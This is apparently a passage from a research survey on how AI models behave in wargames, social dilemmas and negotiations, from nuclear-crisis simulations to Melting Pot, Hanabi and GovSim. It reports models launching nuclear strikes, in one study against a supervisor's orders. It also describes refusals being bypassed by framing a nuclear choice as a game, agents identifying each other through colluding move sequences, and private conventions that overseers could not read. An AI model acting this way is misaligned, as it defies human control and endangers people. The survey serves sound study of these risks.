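No model's score fell significantly over the two weeks, and every model built up its nations' armed forces, even when no one had attacked. But a nation could reach a high score without violence. In the scenario with no recent attack, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 without ever taking a violent action.

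GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes made up 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions in the scenario with no recent attack, an average of 1.2 per simulation. The figure for GPT-4-Base was 7 per cent, and its stated reason for one attack was "We have it! Let's use it." Safety training seems to matter a great deal, although base models are also worse at following instructions in general.

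These models are now old. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study that found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including launching nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Disobeying orders in this way would be a loss of control as well as a bad decision.

### Models beside human experts

Rivera and colleagues had no human players to compare with their models. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, recruited 214 national-security experts to play in 48 teams. The teams advised the American president in a fictional crisis between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. They first set rules for using force, including for a new AI weapon. After the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, the teams planned what to do next. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated teams of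 six in 80 games.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models were no closer to the experts. Even these matches are weak evidence of agreement, because a comparison with 48 human teams could easily miss a real difference.

All three models chose more often than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. After a restrained first move, 65 per cent of the expert teams took aggressive action in the second, compared with 73 to 86 per cent of the simulated teams.

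The models were poor at imitating particular people. Members of a simulated team rarely disagreed, and describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change what the team did. Instructions did change the team's behavior, but not always as intended. When Lamparth and colleagues added the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, possibly because the president's first priority was to protect American lives.

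### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) staged longer contests between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each of 21 games, two models led rival nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union. Each turn, both models announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Nuclear options carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that made the action more severe, and only the side responsible knew that it was an accident.

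Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets, in 95 per cent of games. The only exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. The 95 per cent figure counts every choice at or above the level of a tactical strike, including two higher options that only threaten cities, so the share of games in which a side fired a nuclear weapon may be lower. Players also had many chances to choose a nuclear strike. The average game had about 31 choices, and if each carried an independent one-in-ten chance of a strike, about 96 per cent of games would include at least one.

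All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Models reached that level three times: Gemini chose it deliberately once, and twice an accident escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 options. The mildest option any model chose was to return to its pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 7 per cent of choices. When a model made a nuclear threat or strike, its opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

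GPT-5.2 escalated much more when a game had a deadline. It seldom reached the level of a tactical strike in games without one, and lost all four of those games against other models. When there was a deadline, it reached that level in every game and won six out of eight, partly because its opponents predicted restraint from its earlier behavior. Payne concludes that a model that looks safe in one setting can be dangerous in another.

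The deadline may not be the only cause, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios from the games without them. In one, the briefing warned of an imminent nuclear attack and stated that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate." Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate the two.

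The scoring also favoured escalation. Whichever side took the more severe action gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that kept to conventional weapons while its opponent used a nuclear one usually lost territory, as did a side that made a concession. Civilian deaths did not affect the score. The models saw verbal descriptions of the options without the numbers behind them, but they saw the results of earlier turns and could learn from them that escalation gained territory.

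This structure is closer to pure conflict than to the repeated prisoner's dilemma Payne likens it to. One side's territorial gain was always the other's loss, and the only joint benefits of restraint were keeping forces intact and avoiding mutual destruction. In Fearon's account of war, by contrast, there is nearly always a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. Payne's games show how models try to win a crisis, but they are a poor test of whether models would find such a deal.

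### Benchmarks of single decisions

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) asks models for advice on many separate situations, with no opponent. It reports that Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 72B recommended significantly more escalation than the other models tested. Models also often recommended less forceful action when advising China and Russia than when advising the United States and Britain.

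*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 76 of its 151 scenarios, a nuclear-armed state in a crisis could do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force. Depending on the model, between 8 and 23 per cent of answers recommended a nuclear threat or strike. Strikes made up less than 2 per cent of every model's answers, and Claude never recommended one.

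The models' advice often changed when a question was repeated, which an official who asked only once would not see. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others.

Answers also varied with the country the model was advising. Nuclear threats and strikes made up 31 per cent of recommendations to North Korea and 10 per cent of those to the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since some states do rely on early nuclear threats. Wording had a smaller effect. Adding that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the share by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. It had no significant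 effect on the other five models.

On the arms-control questions, GLM-4.7 and Gemini declined to join agreements about 70 per cent of the time when they could only accept or refuse. Jensen and colleagues then repeated a small sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. Models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Conditional cooperation is how two players get out of a prisoner's dilemma, so a test that leaves it out can make models look less cooperative than they are.

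### A launch that always wins

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes a test in which nine models each had a single move in a contest between two countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons. Each model advised the armed country, whose leaders expected to win. A launch guaranteed victory without risk of retaliation, and the instructions did not mention civilians or ethics. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game.

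GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in at least 83 per cent of runs under every condition, even when their country was far ahead and would have won anyway.

Other models were sensitive to language. In the scenario where its country was far ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none of 30 runs in Japanese. Touchent suggests this may be because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on their victims. Adding an instruction to reason in English, though unrelated to strategy, raised the launch rate on the English prompt to 93 per cent, while an instruction to reason in Japanese produced a rate of 37 per cent on the same prompt.

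### Whether the models or the rules are to blame

The studies measure nuclear use in different units, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but the contrast between designs is large:

| Study | Could a player win? | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | No | 0 to 0.2% of actions (about 7% for the base model) |
| Jensen and colleagues | No | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Yes, mainly by gaining territory | 95% of games, counting some threats |
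| Touchent | Yes, and a launch always won | 0 to 100% of runs, depending on model, scenario and language |

One reading is that models escalate too readily. Rivera and colleagues did not reward military strength, and disarmament improved a nation's standing in other ways, yet every model built up its arms. Some of Touchent's models launched when they had no need to. Payne's rules did not force players to use nuclear weapons, since GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns without using them.

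The other explanation is that the games reward escalation, or that the models learned it from their training texts. The best evidence that the rules matter comes from GPT-5.2, which took part in three of the studies and hardly ever recommended a nuclear strike in the one without a winner. As for the texts, Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they subside, but they did not test this. They also gave some of their simulated nations conflicting ambitions, so there was rivalry even in scenarios where no one had attacked.

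The rules probably explain most of the very high rates of nuclear use, but they don't explain why models behaved so differently under the same rules, or why none of Payne's models made even a symbolic concession when it was losing. A habit learned from training texts would still be a concern, because the model would keep it in real use. A government could recreate the conditions of Payne's games by telling an AI adviser to win before a deadline.

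### What the simulations leave out

These studies can show a model's tendencies under a given prompt and how models differ, but they do not measure how officials would use a model's advice. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model's influence would therefore probably come through the options and assessments it gives to leaders. An official might discard a reckless suggestion, or might come to see nuclear threats as normal after reading enough of them. Lamparth and colleagues had experts and models play separately, so their study cannot show how officials would respond to a model's advice either.

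It is also unclear whether the models treat the crisis as fiction. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the actions would have real consequences, but calling the nations Red and Purple might have led the models to treat it as fiction anyway. Touchent's models answered more freely when the decision was only a game, so people could get similar answers about a real crisis by disguising it as a game.

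These percentages also can't be converted into a probability of war. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares models' choices with the behaviour of states in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015, which is a useful outside standard. But that record contains no nuclear exchange between great powers, and Payne points out that this may be partly due to luck.

### A test that would separate the explanations

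Researchers could replay Payne's games with the same models and stories, but with scoring that heavily penalizes both sides for nuclear use and rewards each side more for a settlement than for fighting. They would tell the models the scoring in advance. If the original rules caused the escalation, nuclear use should fall sharply. If the models kept using nuclear weapons even when doing so made them lose, the cause would be the models themselves.

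Researchers could test the influence of training texts by keeping the scoring but retelling the story as a dispute between two companies, with no military language. If a model compromised as a company but escalated as a superpower, its choices would probably reflect training texts about superpowers. Researchers would need to run each version many times, with and without a deadline, because the same model often gives different answers to the same question.

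Human players should take part in every version. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares models with students in four geopolitical simulations, so the method is practical, though experienced officials would be a better comparison. If human players also used nuclear weapons in nearly every game under Payne's original rules, the 95 per cent rate he found with models would reflect the game's design more than the models' behaviour.

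## Game environments for trained agents

When a language model escalates in a simulated crisis, it is hard to tell whether the simulation's rules or the model's training texts caused it. Agents that learn a game from scratch by reinforcement learning are not trained on text, so researchers can change one rule, train new agents and attribute the difference in behaviour to that rule. Researchers have identified several causes of conflict and cooperation this way. They have also found that agents which cooperate well with their training partners often fail to cooperate with unfamiliar ones, which is a problem for any plan that relies on AI systems from rival developers working together.

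### Cooperation as a course of action

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, built games in which cooperation is a property of an agent's policy, meaning its whole rule for choosing actions, rather than a single choice as in the prisoner's dilemma. Fishing has the same structure as these games, since a fleet cooperates by holding back for a whole season, and one cast of the net isn't enough to tell whether it has done so.

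In the game Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 point each, and each apple reappears after a delay. A player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a while. Firing earns no points, but removing the other player leaves all the apples to the shooter. The researchers varied how long apples took to reappear and how long removed players stayed out, and trained the agents for 40 million steps. The agents fired often when apples were scarce or removals were long, and less when apples were plentiful or removals were short. It was already known that scarcity can cause fights, but these agents had no instruction to fight and no direct reward for it.

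To check that Gathering was a social dilemma, Leibo and colleagues took agents from the peaceful settings as cooperators and agents from the aggressive settings as defectors, paired them in every combination and put their scores in a two-by-two table. Such a table counts as a social dilemma if it meets three conditions:

- Mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection, and more than being exploited.
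- Mutual cooperation pays more than an even chance of exploiting or being exploited.
- A player gains by defecting against a cooperator (greed), by defecting against a defector (fear), or both.

The prisoner's dilemma described earlier passes, since 3 is more than 1 or 0 and also more than 2.5, the average of 5 and 0. It contains both greed and fear. Gathering and Wolfpack also turned out to be prisoner's dilemmas. In Wolfpack, a hunting game, two wolves share a reward if both are near the prey when one catches it. Yet some changes to the set-up made cooperation more likely in one game and less likely in the other. Real conflicts with the same simple payoff table may therefore need different remedies.

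### How Melting Pot tests agents among strangers

Agents can look cooperative when they have merely learned each other's habits. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, therefore proposed a test with unfamiliar partners:

1. A developer trains a group of agents in a "substrate", which consists of a map, its objects and its physical rules. The agents can practise there as much as the developer likes.
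2. The testers separately train a "background population" of bots, which the developer's agents never meet in training. They can give the bots special rewards to produce particular characters, such as one that cleans a river only if others are cleaning it.
3. The testers put both groups into the substrate, and the developer's agents have to cope without further training.
4. The score is the average reward of the developer's agents. It leaves out what the bots receive.

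A scenario combines a substrate with a background population. In "resident" scenarios, the developer's agents are the majority and receive a few visitors. In "visitor" scenarios, they are the minority and may have to follow local customs. Leibo and colleagues compare the developer to a carmaker that does not know whether its self-driving cars will be rare or make up most of the traffic.

The first version of Melting Pot had more than 80 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) enlarged the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, most of them with mixed motives.

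### Sharing an orchard

In one group of substrates, Commons Harvest, players earn 1 point for each apple they eat. An eaten apple may grow back, but its chance of doing so depends on how many apples remain within two squares. The waiting times below follow from the probabilities:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 2.5% | 40 steps |
| 2 | 0.5% | 200 steps |
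| 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 steps |
| None | 0 | Never regrows |

A player alone in the orchard has no reason to eat the last apple in a patch until the game is nearly over. When there are other players, one of them may eat the apple if the first player leaves it. Self-interested agents typically overharvest, and the patches die out.

In a variant of the game, the apples grow in rooms that one player can defend. Agents can learn to shut others out and harvest sparingly, which saves the apples but leaves the players outside with little. Taking turns would be fairer, but Agapiou and colleagues had never seen agents learn to do it. Their scoring would not have encouraged it either, because it doesn't measure how evenly the points are spread.

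One scenario in the open orchard adds two bots that overharvest but never fire a beam. The five agents under test do best if they restrain their own harvesting and use their beams to keep the bots away from the patches. This resembles, on a small scale, the hoped-for situation in which a majority of AI systems contain a harmful one, although the harmful agents here are outnumbered and never fight back.

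Agapiou and colleagues tried several standard training methods. On three groups of substrates, including the cooking games, the trained agents did hardly better than random players. On most others they beat random play but left much room for improvement. The scores can mislead, because the scale usually ran from 0 for a random player to 1 for an agent trained on the test scenario itself. In a coin-collecting game, the random player did so badly that every trained agent appeared successful, though none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random player beat all the trained agents because it stayed out of the way of the competent bots.

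### The 2023 contest

A public contest in 2023 attracted more than 600 participants. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 teams reached the final, which used 51 new scenarios in four substrates, and that eight of those teams beat the best earlier result. The winning entry followed a separate set of handwritten rules for each substrate and did no learning.

The organisers wanted agents to achieve their goals in ways that also promoted social welfare, but ranked teams only on their own agents' rewards. Many high-ranking teams left the background bots badly off. In one recorded game, two agents from the same team killed the only outsider and then shared the territory.

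The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* explains how the winning entry's agents recognised each other in this territory game. They began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots, and attacked any neighbour that did not perform it. The contest provided no way to send messages, so the agents used these moves to identify themselves. This comes close to collusion, but people designed the method, so it is not evidence that trained agents would invent it. Trivedi and colleagues found that hand-written entries neglected the bots' welfare more severely than trained ones did.

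*Beyond the high score*, a later analysis by Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), gives another reason to distrust the ranking. It estimated each entry's abilities from its pattern of results across scenarios. The top entries were more likely to score highly in scenarios that did not call for cooperation, and some lower-scoring entries were better cooperators. The contest therefore showed that teams could raise the score, but not that they had made agents more cooperative. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they should have used several measures of welfare.

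### Why self-taught partners fail with strangers

Partners can fail even when their interests are identical. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed the card game Hanabi, in which players win or lose together, as a test for AI. Each player can see everyone's cards except their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints and try to stack the cards in the right order, with one stack for each of five colours. A perfect score is 25.

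Researchers often train Hanabi agents by self-play, in which an agent plays with copies of itself. The copies can settle on a private code. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a hint of "blue" that tells the partner to play the first card from the left, whatever its colour. The code works between copies but misleads any other partner. Training doesn't discourage such codes, because the reward doesn't depend on whether a stranger could work them out.

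Chance can determine which convention agents learn. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) describes 30 training runs on a tiny version of Hanabi that used the same method but started from different random settings. Some runs arrived at different conventions, and players from those runs miscoordinated when paired with each other.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) proposed a remedy. The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so a trainer can relabel them for one partner and not the other. A code that depends on the word "blue" then stops working during training, and the agents have to find conventions that work despite the relabelling. In experiments, these agents played better with unfamiliar AI partners and with people. However, someone has to tell the algorithm which features are interchangeable, and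 *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) notes that finding them automatically is computationally hard. Cui, Hu and colleagues instead trained a sequence of agents, each of which learned to play with the one before it, and got competitive results.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) found a similar weakness in agents trained to play the cooking game Overcooked. The agents played very well with copies of themselves, but when paired with a computer model of human play, they did significantly worse than agents designed for that model. The pattern was the same with real people, though weaker.

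Part of this weakness may have little to do with conventions. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), Gessler, Ellis and colleagues improved agents' training by including situations that might arise with unfamiliar partners. They concluded that the original game was unsuitable for testing coordination with strangers, and built a new version in which players know different things. People may also dislike an agent that scores well, since in the Hanabi experiments in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), a human–AI team's score only weakly predicted how much the person liked the AI.

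### Diplomacy with and without a winner

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control European powers, negotiate in private and then move simultaneously, and they can break their promises. In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning program and negotiated with human players in ordinary English. Cicero showed that an AI system could form alliances with people who did not share its goals. But players in the standard game cooperate to defeat someone else, so skill at it shows that a system can cooperate but is weak evidence that it is disposed to. Some critics also object that research on playing such games advances general AI capability.

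*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) changes the scoring to reward peace and analyses mutual disarmament as a possible equilibrium. This makes aggression easier to interpret, because a player no longer has to conquer its neighbours to do well. In games played by language models, more communication correlated with higher welfare, but this may be because peaceful players talk more. The study also included games in which some powers set out to exploit the others. Even when the scoring rewards peace, a country that disarms may tempt an armed neighbour to attack.

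### Rewarding agents for others' gains

The most direct way to train cooperative agents is to make each one benefit when the others do. After each step of a game, the trainer averages all the players' rewards, and each agent learns from that average instead of its own reward.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other player does. Mutual cooperation still gives each player 3 points, and mutual defection gives each 1. But if only one cooperates, each now gets 2.5, instead of 0 for the cooperator and 5 for the defector. If the other player cooperates, cooperating therefore earns 3 points rather than 2.5, and if the other player defects, it earns 2.5 rather than 1.

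An agent trained on shared rewards learns to cooperate even with defectors, so a partner that keeps its own points can earn 5 every round while the agent earns none. Shared rewards also make learning harder. In a group of seven, an agent's reward depends mostly on what the other six did, so the algorithm can't easily identify which of the agent's actions helped, and an agent that does nothing may receive as much as one that works.

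In Melting Pot, agents trained with shared rewards did worse overall than self-interested ones, but better in some social dilemmas, including the open orchard. In Clean Up, where someone has to stop eating to clean a river that everyone depends on, only the agents with shared rewards learned to do significantly better than random players. Agapiou and colleagues infer that to do well across the suite, an agent would have to balance self-interest and concern for others according to the circumstances. Outside the laboratory, a company can share rewards among its own agents, but it has little reason to train them to value a competitor's profits.

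### Shaping how an opponent learns

Opponent shaping leaves agents self-interested but accounts for the fact that their opponents are also learning. The best-known early method, LOLA, dates from 2018. An ordinary learning algorithm adjusts an agent's behaviour as if the opponent would stay the same. Before each adjustment, LOLA predicts how the opponent will learn from the agent's behaviour and estimates how that learning will affect the agent's reward. An agent may therefore give up some reward now if doing so trains its opponent to cooperate.

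LOLA relies on assumptions about how the opponent learns, and it looks only a short way ahead. M-FOS, a 2022 method, avoids both problems, as *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) explains. M-FOS treats a long series of games as one larger game and learns by trial and error how to influence the opponent's behaviour to its own advantage.

A more recent version, Advantage Alignment, can handle larger groups and complicated environments. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives its formula, which for two players amounts to:

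Adjusted advantage = own advantage now + w × (own past advantages) × (other's advantage now)

An action's "advantage" is how much better it turns out than the agent's usual behaviour would. The adjustment adds up past advantages, counting recent ones more, and w sets its strength. Training makes actions with a high adjusted advantage more common.

Suppose an action lowers the agent's score by 1 and raises its partner's by 1, and w is 1. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, the adjusted advantage is −1 + 1 × 2 × 1 = 1, so the agent learns to help. If they add up to −2, the adjusted advantage is −3, and it learns not to. The partner then learns through training that it does better when it treats the agent well, so reciprocity emerges from self-interest, much as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

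Opponent shaping works only on an opponent that is still learning, and many deployed systems will not be. The shaping agent is also trained for its own reward, so it might teach a partner to give in to threats if that earns more reward than teaching it to return favours.

### From game agents to language models

Scores from these environments are now mainly of historical interest, but the research has continued. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt sequential social dilemmas in faster software because older environments took a lot of computation to run. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) still considered coordination with humans an open problem, so in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* they released 3,079 human Hanabi games and created artificial partners that imitate people. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) argues that mixed-motive games still get less systematic attention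 than purely cooperative or competitive ones.

Several organisers of the Melting Pot contest helped run a successor for language-model agents, called Concordia, and *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* applies shaping to such agents. The earlier results do not show how language models tend to behave. The standard agents in Gathering had two small layers of 32 artificial neurons each and no prior knowledge of property, promises or war. Their aggression came from the reward and the setting. A language model has habits learned from human writing and later training, so it might share when apples are scarce or fight when they are plentiful.

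The mechanisms in these games may carry over to language models better than the behaviour does. If a company used reinforcement learning to train copies of a language model to work together, with no reward for being understood by outsiders, the copies could develop private conventions as Hanabi agents do. They would seem to cooperate very well until they had to work with another company's agents or a person had to check what they were telling each other.

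## Tests of language models in social dilemmas and negotiations

Language models differ widely in how they play social dilemmas. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on the same 490 prisoner's dilemmas, each written as a realistic story. Claude 4.5 Opus, playing against itself, reached the best joint result 98 per cent of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so 2 per cent of the time.

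A model may score low because it misread the game, because it followed an instruction to look after itself, or because it understood the game but favored its own gain. Clearer rules would help in the first case and a different instruction in the second, but neither would change a model that favored its own gain without being told to.

### Repeated games between two players

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B play one another in 1,224 games of ten rounds each. The games came from six families, ranging from games where both players want the same result to the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers scored each model by dividing its points by the most it could have earned if both players had served its interests. GPT-4 did best, with 0.85 overall and 0.87 in the prisoner's dilemma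 family.

A model can score higher on this measure by exploiting its partner than by cooperating, so a high score does not show that it cooperated. In the researchers' standard prisoner's dilemma, each player got 8 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 10 and its partner got none. A model that defected in every round against a partner that always cooperated would score 1.0, while one that always cooperated with that partner would score 0.8.

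GPT-4 began by cooperating but defected in every remaining round once its opponent had defected. One opponent was a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 defected in all nine, which gave it 90 points and the program 10. If GPT-4 had cooperated from the second round on, it would have had 72 points and the program 82. Defecting therefore gained GPT-4 18 points but reduced the pair's total by 54. GPT-4 was also told how many rounds there would be, which makes constant defection the equilibrium, so we cannot tell from this result whether the model was selfish or had correctly solved the game.

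Changing the prompt helped explain GPT-4's behaviour. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that its opponent would defect only once, GPT-4 defected in every round, so it had not simply misjudged its opponent. But when they mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes, it went back to cooperating after a defection.

GPT-4 did worse in a game called Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but one prefers football and the other ballet. They score only if they choose the same event, which earns 10 points for the person who prefers it and 7 for the other. People often solve this by taking turns. GPT-4 kept choosing its favourite, even when paired with a program that alternated, so the two met in only half the rounds. It earned 50 points over ten rounds, when it could have earned 85 by alternating in step with the program.

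Selfishness can't explain a choice that left GPT-4 35 points worse off. GPT-4 had also recognized the pattern, because when the researchers asked it to predict the program's next move, it was right from the fifth round onwards. When they had it make this prediction before choosing its own move, it started taking turns. In a further experiment, 195 people played against GPT-4 with or without this prediction step. With the step, players coordinated successfully more often in Battle of the Sexes and mutually cooperated slightly more often in the prisoner's dilemma.

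Other studies of early models are more favourable. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) reports that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma than people usually do. It also criticises earlier work for assuming that models understood the rules. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), models played a tournament against 240 classical strategies and did at least as well as the best of them, such as tit for tat, but adapted to changes less well than people. Most of these models are now several generations old, and even when they were new, they behaved differently from one another.

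### Sharing a fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a lake for 12 months. The lake starts with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, see what everyone caught, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to a limit of 100 tons, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends permanently. Two other scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river, use the same mathematics.

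If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 remain and double back to 100, so the five can continue indefinitely. Slightly larger catches ruin the lake within months:

| Stock at the start of | Each takes 10 | Each takes 12 | Each takes 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Month 2 | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Month 3 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Month 4 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Agents that take 15 tons each leave 25 tons in the lake, which double to 50. In the second month they try to take 75 tons between them, which empties the lake. Each ends up with 25 tons, compared with 120 from taking 10 a month for a year. They could still save the lake after the first month by catching nothing in the second. The stock would then double back to 100 tons, and each agent would have caught only 5 tons less than if it had taken 10 in both months.

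Because a collapse leaves everyone so much poorer, even a group of selfish agents should try to prevent it. Most of the models failed anyway. Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five in each scenario, and the following models sometimes kept the resource going for the full year:

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average total per agent (best possible: 120) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 66 |
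| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 62 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 32 |

The differences among the top three models mean little because there were so few runs. The other eight models never lasted the year, and several of them emptied the lake in the first month.

When Piatti and colleagues repeated the simulations without conversation for the four models that had survived most often, overuse of the resource rose by about 22 per cent. In most of the original conversations, the agents had agreed on catches at or below the sustainable limit.

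Piatti and colleagues also added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. This lengthened survival by four months on average. They based the sentence on the moral question "What if everybody does that?", but it also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which many models could not work out, so it may have helped by sparing them the calculation. Testing a version that asked the moral question without giving the number would show which part mattered.

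Separate tests suggest that lack of skill was a large part of the problem. When models chose a catch with no group to consider, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30 per cent of the time. Models that did better on this test also kept the resource going longer. However, stronger models tend to do better at most things, so the correlation doesn't prove that this skill was the cause.

In one variation, the researchers added a newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents and told the newcomer to maximise its own profit without regard for the others. The survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent, though in some runs the original agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

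GovSim's survival rates describe models from 2024, and later studies test harder versions of the problem. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents share a fund that doubles each round, as in GovSim. Agents with equal power kept the fund near its maximum, but it collapsed earlier and more often as power became more unequal. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) still reports that groups of agents harm themselves by taking too much from a shared energy supply. Newer models are probably better at the arithmetic, but a group of them may still fail to agree on a limit or keep to it.

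### Reasoning models and public goods

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Some studies have found that this makes them less generous in social dilemmas.

Researchers usually test whether language models cooperate with a public-goods game. For example, four players might each start with 100 points and put any amount into a common pot, which is then doubled and shared equally. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 200. If one player keeps everything while the others contribute everything, that player gets 250 and the others get 150. A player gets back only half a point for each point contributed, so keeping points is always better for the individual.

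*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. Groups with a larger share of o1 agents cooperated less and earned less, and the o1 agents also made the GPT-4o agents less cooperative. Google's models showed the same tendency. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also found that reasoning models became free-riders. One explanation is that a model that calculates for longer is more likely to work out that it can earn more by not contributing.

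The models in *Calculated Greed* were also not told that the game would be repeated, which removed one of the best reasons to contribute. The result is therefore weaker evidence about agents that know they will deal with each other for months.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found no general tendency for reasoning to reduce cooperation. It tested 25 models and compared three pairs of standard and reasoning models. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, cooperated more than its standard counterpart, V3, while reasoning made little difference to how much Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated. All three reasoning models did better in games that test how far ahead a player thinks, so models can improve at strategy without becoming less cooperative.

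*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. The partner's strategy had a very large effect on how much the reasoning models cooperated, larger than its effect on models that did not reason first. This is the expected pattern for players that reciprocate good treatment and punish bad treatment.

To check whether models understood the rules, the same study had them play a "harmony game", in which cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does. Only the reasoning models cooperated every time. Some of the non-reasoning models' cooperation in other games may therefore come from misunderstanding the rules. A model that contributes because it fails to work out that free-riding would score higher is not cooperative in any useful sense, and it may stop contributing once it works this out.

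Giving a model a longer record of past rounds can also reduce cooperation. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 4 Scout always cooperated in a public-goods game when given no record of earlier rounds, but only 70 per cent of the time when given a record of 80. Gemma 3 12B cooperated almost every time, regardless of the record's length. Developers often give agents longer memories to make them more useful, so a test with a short history may overstate how often some of them will cooperate later.

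### Strangers in the Concordia contest

The Concordia contest applied the methods of Melting Pot to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 teams entered agents, all running on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B. The teams wrote only the surrounding software, which managed things such as memory and calculation, so richer teams could not win by paying for a better model.

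The agents had to deal with unfamiliar partners in five kinds of setting. Friends chose a pub, merchants haggled over prices, villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show played social dilemmas. In the fifth, workers decided whether to strike. If enough of them joined, everyone's wages would rise, but a worker who stayed on the job would keep earning a wage in the meantime.

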